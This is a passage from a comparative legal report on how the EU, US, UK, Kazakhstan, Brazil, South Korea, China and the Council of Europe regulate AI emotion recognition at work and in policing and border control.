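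The bill's history can support either side. An earlier draft, as the California Assembly described it, allowed safety tools only under certain conditions, including that they not use AI to infer emotions. The legislature removed that explicit condition, which helps employers. But it narrowed the bill after complaints that earlier drafts might cover security cameras and systems that detect tired drivers, which can work without reading emotions. The stricter reading seems better, because otherwise any employer could call its mood monitoring a safety measure.

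The ban also covers public employers, including cities and counties, so it protects local police officers but not the people they question. A state generally cannot regulate the federal government directly, so the ban does not cover CBP officers at Los Angeles airport either. *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) describes a further exemption for aircraft development and defence work, which applies only where monitoring is reasonably necessary to comply with federal rules or a federal contract.

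The penalty is up to $500 per violation, far below the EU's maximum of €35 million. The total could still be large if each monitored worker counted as a violation, and courts can order an employer to stop. The legislature dropped a clause that would have let workers sue for damages themselves. Rosanes cites an employment lawyer who thinks workers may still be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf under another California law.

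### Illinois and the question of identification

The best-known American law on biometric data is Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since an amendment in 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation.

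The Illinois law does not mention emotions, but it can still apply to emotion recognition because many systems start by measuring points on the face. Vendors have a good defence if their software cannot identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California decided that the law does not cover face data that cannot identify a person. Illinois courts are not bound by that reading. If they follow it, the law would not cover a shop camera in Chicago that reads customers' moods but cannot identify them, for much the same reason that emotion scores often do not get special protection under the GDPR.

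State and local agencies and contractors working for them are exempt, so the law has little effect on police, even when a private company runs the software.

### Data protection law in the United Kingdom

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warned organisations that they could discriminate against people by relying on emotion recognition. In October 2022, its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said that such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The ICO had not seen any emotion recognition system that met the requirements of data protection law.

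The warning did not ban the technology, and more detailed rules have been slow to follow. The ICO's guidance of February 2024 covers biometric recognition, which means using biometric data to identify people. The ICO had planned a second phase on classifying people by their biometrics, which would fit emotion recognition much better. In a strategy published in June 2025, it promised to set a high bar for the lawful use of AI that infers emotions or intentions. Police forces can infer from this promise that the ICO is sceptical, but not what evidence would satisfy it.

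A British employer that wants to monitor staff emotions must therefore justify doing so under general data protection law. The ICO has enforced that law against other biometric monitoring. In 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers, because the company had not shown that this was necessary when it could have used ID cards. Emotion scores would probably be harder to justify as necessary, since they are less reliable than a face match.

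The UK kept most of the EU's data protection law after Brexit, including the gap that leaves most emotion scores without special protection. This gap matters more now because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions, except those that involve sensitive data. A public body could now argue that it may use an emotion score to make a fully automated decision, as long as it tells the person and lets them contest the result.

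From 2007, some local councils in the UK tested voice analysis as a lie detector on people claiming benefits, but the government dropped the idea in 2010 after disappointing results. Probation services can require some released sex offenders and terrorists to take polygraph tests, though prosecutors cannot use the results as evidence against them in a criminal trial. In Belgium and Poland, by contrast, the person must consent to the test.

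### The Home Office's proposed police law

British police have no statute specific to facial recognition. They rely on their general powers, together with data protection, equality and human rights law. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied those laws and found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force had also not done enough to check the software for bias. A force that used emotion recognition would face the same questions about discretion and bias, and the question of bias would be difficult to answer given the racial gaps that Khan and Stinson found.

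On 4 December 2025 the Home Office, the interior ministry, opened a consultation on a new legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies. It asked whether the framework should also cover "inferential" technology, which analyses people's bodies and movements to infer things such as their emotions or actions. The ministry also proposed a single regulator for police use of these tools.

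Including emotion recognition would be sensible, because police could otherwise buy a tool that infers intentions without facing the new rules for facial matching. But inclusion could also make the technology easier to use, because a law that set out when police may infer emotions would give them the explicit legal basis they now lack. Annex III of the AI Act avoids this problem, at least formally, by making clear that listing a use does not authorise it.

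The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. Parliament does not appear to have passed a framework since. Until it does, a police force that wanted to try emotion recognition would have to justify it under general law, much as Network Rail could when it tested emotion software at stations.

### Faces at the British border

The UK has gone further with other facial technologies at its borders, and its approach to them shows how it might govern emotion recognition there. In October 2026, Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that finds and removes people with no right to stay, set rules for its use of live facial recognition. McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that the rules cover watchlist safeguards, cooperation with police and accuracy thresholds.

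These rules would be hard to adapt to emotions. A watchlist limits the search to particular people, whereas a system designed to detect fear has to assess everyone in front of the camera. An accuracy threshold would also be of little use, because Immigration Enforcement could not check whether the people it flagged were afraid.

Facial age estimation is a closer parallel, because it infers something about a person without identifying them. The Home Office has decided to use it on asylum seekers whose age is in dispute. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Foxglove, Human Rights Watch and 60 other organisations wrote to the border security minister to object, because they were concerned about its use on children (Collings, 2026, *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation*).

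Age is a matter of fact, so developers can at least test the software on people whose birth dates they know. Even good systems are off by about three years on average, which is a serious problem when deciding whether someone is 17 or 19. If officials wrongly treat a child as an adult, the child may be housed with adult strangers. Faces may also age differently after months of hunger and exposure, and few people who have been through that have reliable documents to check the software's estimates against.

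The plan suggests that official scepticism about emotion recognition might not prevent its use at the border. The Home Office is willing to use an imperfect inference where officials already have to make a difficult judgement, and assessing an asylum seeker's credibility is at least as difficult as assessing age. If it accepts "better than the current guess" as its standard for age, it could do the same for lie detection. It would then need evidence that the software judged credibility better than its caseworkers, which the iBorderCtrl trials did not produce.

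### How the three systems compare

| | EU | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Emotion recognition banned, with medical and safety exceptions | No national ban; lie detectors mostly banned for private employers; Californian ban due in January 2027 | No ban; employers must justify it under data protection law |
| Police | High-risk rules from December 2027 | OMB memo for federal agencies; state law for most police | General law; new framework under discussion |
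| Borders | High-risk rules from December 2027 | OMB memo, if the tool is high-impact | General law and the Home Office's own policies |
| Intelligence | Outside the AI Act | Exempt from the memo's risk rules | A separate part of data protection law |

In the EU, the UK and the US, a border agency may face rules as an employer that do not protect travellers. Its officers' own protection varies widely. The EU protects them from emotion recognition, British officers can invoke data protection law, and American applicants may have to take a polygraph test to get the job.

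The EU's rules are the hardest for a government to undo. Lifting the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace would take new EU legislation. OMB replaced its own safeguards after about a year without a vote in Congress, and the Home Office can also revise its internal policies. But American courts may give a wronged worker more practical help, because someone who can sue under the 1988 Act or the Illinois law doesn't have to wait for a regulator.

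Of the three, the UK has the most unusual rules for intelligence agencies. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ must follow their own part of the Data Protection Act 2018, which requires them to process personal data lawfully and fairly. The ICO supervises them, but ministers can certify that national security exempts them from many of these duties. The 2025 Act also lets ministers put police under the intelligence services' rules when the two work together to protect national security. Counter-terrorism police who joined MI5 in analysing a suspect's voice for fear might therefore be subject to looser rules than in an ordinary investigation.

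## What do other countries' AI laws and international treaties say?

Kazakhstan bans AI that determines people's emotions without their consent, including at police stations and borders, but the ban does not apply where another law permits the use. Brazil's Senate has passed a bill that would classify emotion recognition as high-risk. South Korea's AI law and China's facial recognition rules do not mention it, but China has drafted rules that would require chatbot companies to assess their users' emotions. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI treaty that lets each government decide what to ban.

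| | Is emotion recognition named? | Is any use banned? | Are police and borders covered? | Is national security exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan (law) | Yes | Yes, without consent, unless another law allows it | Silent, so the general ban applies | Silent |
| Brazil (bill) | Yes, as high-risk | Not by name | Yes, both | Only national defence |
| South Korea (law) | No | No | Criminal investigation is listed; borders are not | Yes, for certain systems used only for defence or national security |
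| China (facial recognition measures) | No | No | Cameras in public places are covered; borders are not named | No general exemption, but other laws allow secrecy |
| Council of Europe (AI convention) | No | No, but states must consider bans | Yes, as public authorities | Yes |

### Kazakhstan's ban and its two exits

Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated 17 November 2025, took effect in January 2026. Article 17(3) prohibits creating or operating AI systems with any of seven capabilities. The sixth is determining a person's emotions without their consent, "except in cases provided for by the laws" of Kazakhstan.

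On paper this is much broader than the EU's ban. It applies in shops, streets and passport halls as well as offices and schools. It also covers systems that don't use biometric data, so an employer would need its workers' consent to run sentiment analysis on their emails. Horiuchi's two versions of the same score, one from brain signals and one from old posts, would get the same treatment.

The first exception is consent. A Kazakh employer could ask staff to sign a form agreeing to the monitoring, whereas the EU's workplace ban applies even if a worker agrees. Kazakhstan's AI law does not define consent or require it to be freely given. A job applicant who refused might not get the job, and a traveller might not get across the border. The EU's Court of Justice gave little weight to an asylum seeker's consent in the inkblot case because of this kind of pressure.

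The law also sets no accuracy standard for emotion recognition. It treats the technology as a privacy problem, while the EU's legislators also had doubts about the science.

The second exception covers uses that another law provides for, and it matters more for security agencies. The AI law has no exemption for police, border guards or intelligence services. Its drafters considered the security services in Article 13, which excuses "special state bodies" from sharing data with the national AI platform, but they did not excuse these bodies from Article 17. A police force that wants to analyse a suspect's face secretly therefore needs another law that provides for it.

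The wording leaves unclear how specific that law must be, and there is no widely known ruling on the question. A strict court could require a law that mentions emotions, but a government could argue that its general legislation on covert investigations is enough. In that case, the ban would restrict police very little.

Kazakhstan's ban also doesn't mention intentions. A vendor could argue that a lie detector determines whether a statement is true, not what the speaker feels. The European Commission's draft guidelines leave room for the same argument. If it succeeded in Kazakhstan, the product would fall outside this ban, whereas in the EU it would move to another entry on the high-risk list.

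Enforcement in Kazakhstan looks weak. According to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, the new administrative offence mainly covers failing to disclose that AI produced some content and causing harm by using AI. If a hidden camera analysed someone's emotions, that person would apparently have to show harm, though data protection law might offer another route. Auditors must check AI systems for prohibited capabilities, but the AI law requires an audit only if the owner wants the system on an official list of trusted systems, which a company selling covert emotion recognition has no reason to seek.

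### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is the closest of these texts to the AI Act, but it is not yet law. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023).

The bill has been stalled in the Chamber since then. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação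 da IA é analisada*, 2026). If the Chamber changes the text, the bill goes back to the Senate.

The rapporteur Gomes set out the Senate committee's late 2024 text of Brazil's AI bill in *Complementação de Voto*. Article 14 lists emotion recognition as high-risk, along with immigration and border control systems that help decide who may enter the country and tools that authorities use to assess the credibility of evidence. Monitoring workers' behaviour is also high-risk, but the bill has no equivalent of the EU's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace. A Brazilian call centre could therefore track its agents' anger if it met the high-risk duties and obeyed data protection law.

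The entry on emotions covers "biometric identification and authentication systems" for recognising emotions, and Article 4 defines both identification and authentication by their aim of establishing or confirming who someone is. Read literally, the entry would miss a camera that labels strangers as angry without identifying them. A court might reject that reading because it would leave the entry covering very little. The problem is smaller at the border, since the separate entry on immigration applies whatever technology the agency uses.

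One of the bill's prohibitions doesn't mention emotions but could cover some emotion recognition. Article 13 bans AI that assesses people's personality traits, characteristics or past behaviour to estimate their risk of committing a crime. Unlike the AI Act's similar ban, it doesn't include the word "solely", so adding verifiable facts about a traveller would not exempt a "smuggling risk" score from the ban.

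Police could argue that a moment of fear is not a "characteristic". They could also point to Article 14, which lists predicting offences from profiles of individuals as high-risk, so the bill seems to ban a practice in one article and regulate it in the next. In its briefing *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 Brazilian civil society groups, asks deputies to resolve the conflict by moving crime prediction to the banned list.

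The coalition also wants to move emotion recognition there. It objects that expressions differ between people and cultures, and compares the technology to the work of Cesare Lombroso, the 19th-century criminologist who claimed to recognise born criminals by their bodies. Its proposed article would ban emotion recognition in "public or semi-open" places, except for supervised therapy with informed consent. The article would also ban any use in predictive policing or automated assessment of behaviour.

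This is almost the reverse of the EU's choice. It would protect a passenger in a station, whom the EU ban does not cover. But it might not protect a worker in a closed office, depending on how courts read "semi-open" and the clause on assessing behaviour.

Deputies may well loosen the Senate's limits on facial recognition. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* reports that the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, called them "too restrictive" because they would affect public security. The organisation replies that the Senate's exceptions already cover every current police use of facial recognition in Brazil. Given his view, Ribeiro is unlikely to add a ban on emotion recognition in policing.

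In other respects the committee text is stricter on the state than the AI Act:

- It exempts only systems developed and used exclusively for national defence. An intelligence service investigating a suspected spy could rely on this only if a court treated its work as defence.
- People have a right to know that they are interacting with an AI system, and the only exception is for systems dedicated to cybersecurity and cyberdefence. The AI Act also excuses systems for detecting crime. It is less clear that a person walking past a camera is "interacting" with it.
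- People affected by a high-risk system can contest its output and ask for human review, as well as getting an explanation.
- Public bodies must record who used a high-risk system, in which case and why. They must also publish their preliminary risk assessments, preferably online, with no exception for the police.

The last duty may be weaker than it seems, because the same text makes preliminary assessments voluntary, and an agency that never carried one out would have nothing to publish. The coalition wants to make the assessments compulsory.

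### South Korea regulates the supplier

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) describes it as a comprehensive regime like the EU's. But the Act has no list of prohibited practices and does not name emotion recognition.

Its stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in a listed area. The Act lists ten specific areas and lets the government add more by decree, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Bizhankook also counts ten areas in the enforcement decree, including criminal investigation.

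The most relevant area for police is the analysis of biometric information "for criminal investigations or arrest operations". The Act defines biometric information as personal information on characteristics that can identify individuals, such as the face. A face can identify someone even when software analyses it only for signs of fear, so emotion recognition on a suspect probably falls within this area. The examples do not include the voice, but the definition could still cover it because "such as" shows that the list is open-ended.

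Border control is not on the list. A credibility score for an asylum seeker could still qualify under the entry for evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, whose examples are hiring and loans, or it might fall under the entry for government decisions that affect the public. The Act's examples of those decisions concern eligibility for public services and the collection of charges, though Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* summarises the area as "public decision-making", which sounds broad enough to include border checks. Software that only picked out nervous passengers for a document check might fit neither entry.

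The bigger limitation is that the Act places its duties on businesses that develop AI or provide products and services based on it. They must manage risks, arrange human oversight and tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact AI. If a company sells interrogation software to the police, the user is the police force, so the company would have to tell the officers, who already know, but not the suspect. A force that built its own system might count as a developer, but one that bought a finished product would probably have few duties under the Act.

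A suspect is instead an "affected person". The Act's general principles include giving affected persons a meaningful explanation where technically and reasonably possible, but this is much weaker than a right to complain to a regulator about the police.

The Act excludes systems developed and used only for defence or national security, if a presidential decree specifies them. The EU's exclusion is similar, but it does not require governments to describe the exempt systems in a public legal text.

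Lee's *S. Korea* (2025) reports that, before the Act took effect, some people said the draft enforcement decree left AI "effectively unregulated" and paid too little attention to human rights, while others thought it would hurt Korean companies. On emotion recognition, the first group has the better case, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000) and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

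### China: police use without a specific rule

China has the best-documented police use of emotion recognition of these four countries, although the evidence is still thin. It includes accounts from Xinjiang's police stations and from Taigusys, and ARTICLE 19's 2021 review of 27 companies selling emotion recognition in China for public security, education or driving safety. Some of the companies advertised their products for questioning suspects or for spotting dangerous people at checkpoints. Much of the review draws on the vendors' own material, so it is better evidence of police interest than of routine use, and it contains no reliable error rates.

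In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued measures on facial recognition that took effect on 1 June. Anyone may install facial recognition in a public place only if it is needed for public security, and they must put up a clear sign. Organisations must assess the impact before they use facial recognition, and they may not make it the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work.

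These measures define facial recognition as technology that uses facial information to identify individuals. The definition covers a system that matches faces with a watchlist and also scores them for anger, at least for the matching, but not a camera that only scores anger. The measures do not mention emotions, so they neither permit nor prohibit police analysis of a suspect's face for fear.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 fills part of the gap because it applies to state bodies, including the police. They may process personal information only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require. Cameras in public places must be necessary for public security. The law's definition of sensitive information is more open than the GDPR's list, because it covers any information whose misuse could easily harm a person's dignity or safety. A record that someone looked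 frightened during questioning could plausibly qualify.

These are real rules, but they depend on what counts as necessary for public security, and the police have considerable influence over that judgment. State bodies don't have to inform people if doing so would obstruct the bodies' work. The law has no general exemption for national security, but a system can still be kept secret because other laws can require confidentiality. A person in a Xinjiang police station would have little practical chance of contesting an emotion score.

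In 1999 China's Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution authority, told prosecutors that they could use polygraph results to help assess other evidence, but not as evidence. Like the European limits on polygraph evidence, this rule would not stop police from using a deception score to choose their next question.

### When the law requires emotion detection

China's rules for human-like AI services require emotion detection instead of restricting it. These services include companion chatbots that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. A December 2025 draft from the Cyberspace Administration proposed that providers assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user talked clearly about suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency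 contact. The final wording may differ.

A good argument for such a duty is that a company designing a chatbot to win a lonely person's trust should notice when that person is in danger. It can often tell from the words alone, since "I want to die" is much better evidence than a facial expression. Dependence and "extreme emotions" are harder cases because the provider would have to infer them from patterns in private conversations.

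Other jurisdictions would regulate the same product very differently. In Kazakhstan, the provider would need the user's consent to assess their emotions. In the EU, inferring emotions from the text of a chat would not count as emotion recognition, but inferring them from the user's voice would make the system high-risk. The Chinese draft is meant to protect vulnerable users, but a provider that complied with it could end up with a detailed record of its users' emotional states. Police might later ask for that record, which could give the state information that no police camera could collect.

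### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel, Norway and five smaller European states signed that day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It did not have five by the end of 2025.

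More ratifications alone would do little to restrict emotion recognition, because the convention does not mention it. States must ensure that public authorities, including police and border agencies, respect human rights when they use AI. They must also provide remedies and consider whether any uses need a moratorium or ban. A government that considered banning emotion recognition at borders and decided against it would have met that last duty. The parties report to each other, and no court enforces the convention.

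The convention's national security exclusion is broader than the EU's, which applies only to systems used "exclusively" for such purposes. A state need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and the convention does not cover national defence. A government could describe traveller screening as related to national security, even though it is also ordinary border control. Exempt activities must still comply with international human rights law, so the convention does not free a state from the European Convention on Human Rights.

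The Council of Europe had been more specific in January 2021, when the committee for Convention 108, its data protection treaty, issued guidelines on facial recognition. They describe "affect recognition" as an attempt to detect personality, inner feelings, mental health or workers' engagement from images of faces. The committee says that linking affect recognition to hiring, insurance or education poses risks of great concern and "should be prohibited".

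The guidelines came out three months before the European Commission proposed an AI Act with no ban on emotion recognition. Their list resembles the one the EU's legislators finally chose, except that it adds insurance. Like the EU's list, it has no examples about police or borders. The guidelines are not binding, and they discuss police use of facial recognition at length without calling for a ban on analysing suspects' emotions. Campaigners can still fairly argue that the examples are only illustrations and that the reasons for concern apply just as well to an interrogation.

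The debate has since moved beyond the face to broader categories of data. Horiuchi discusses an expert paper for the same committee that covers mental information from brain signals and other sources, though it does not represent the Council of Europe's official position. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology similarly asks states to consider treating any data that allow inferences about mental states as sensitive personal data, whether or not they come from the brain. If a country wrote that into law, an emotion score from a border camera would get the special protection that it usually lacks under EU data protection law. The recommendation is not binding either, and it doesn't specify which duties should apply to which uses.

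### What recurs, and where the EU stands apart

Legal definitions often depend on identification. China's facial recognition measures and Brazil's bill both define their subject as technology that establishes who someone is, so it is doubtful that they cover a camera that identifies nobody. This is less of a problem in South Korea, whose definition depends on what the data could reveal. The definitions probably rely on identification because legislators were thinking about facial recognition, which had already led to wrongful arrests, and added emotions later or not at all. The AI Act's drafters noticed the problem and removed the identification condition. Kazakhstan's drafters avoided it by not mentioning biometric data.

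The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education is also unusual. South Korea and Brazil regulate the assessment of workers as a high-risk use, and Kazakhstan allows emotion recognition if workers consent. None of the four has a rule that protects employees from emotion recognition regardless of the employer's paperwork. A company that sells mood monitoring for offices could therefore lose its EU customers but keep the others.

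On policing and border control, the EU is closer to other countries. No country covered here bans its police from using emotion recognition in all circumstances. Kazakhstan comes nearest, since its police need either consent or a law authorising the use. That rule would be stricter than anything in force in the EU if the law had to name emotion recognition and if consent given to a police officer or border guard did not count. Parliament would then have to debate the use openly before an agency could start, which neither the AI Act's high-risk list nor South Korea's requires.
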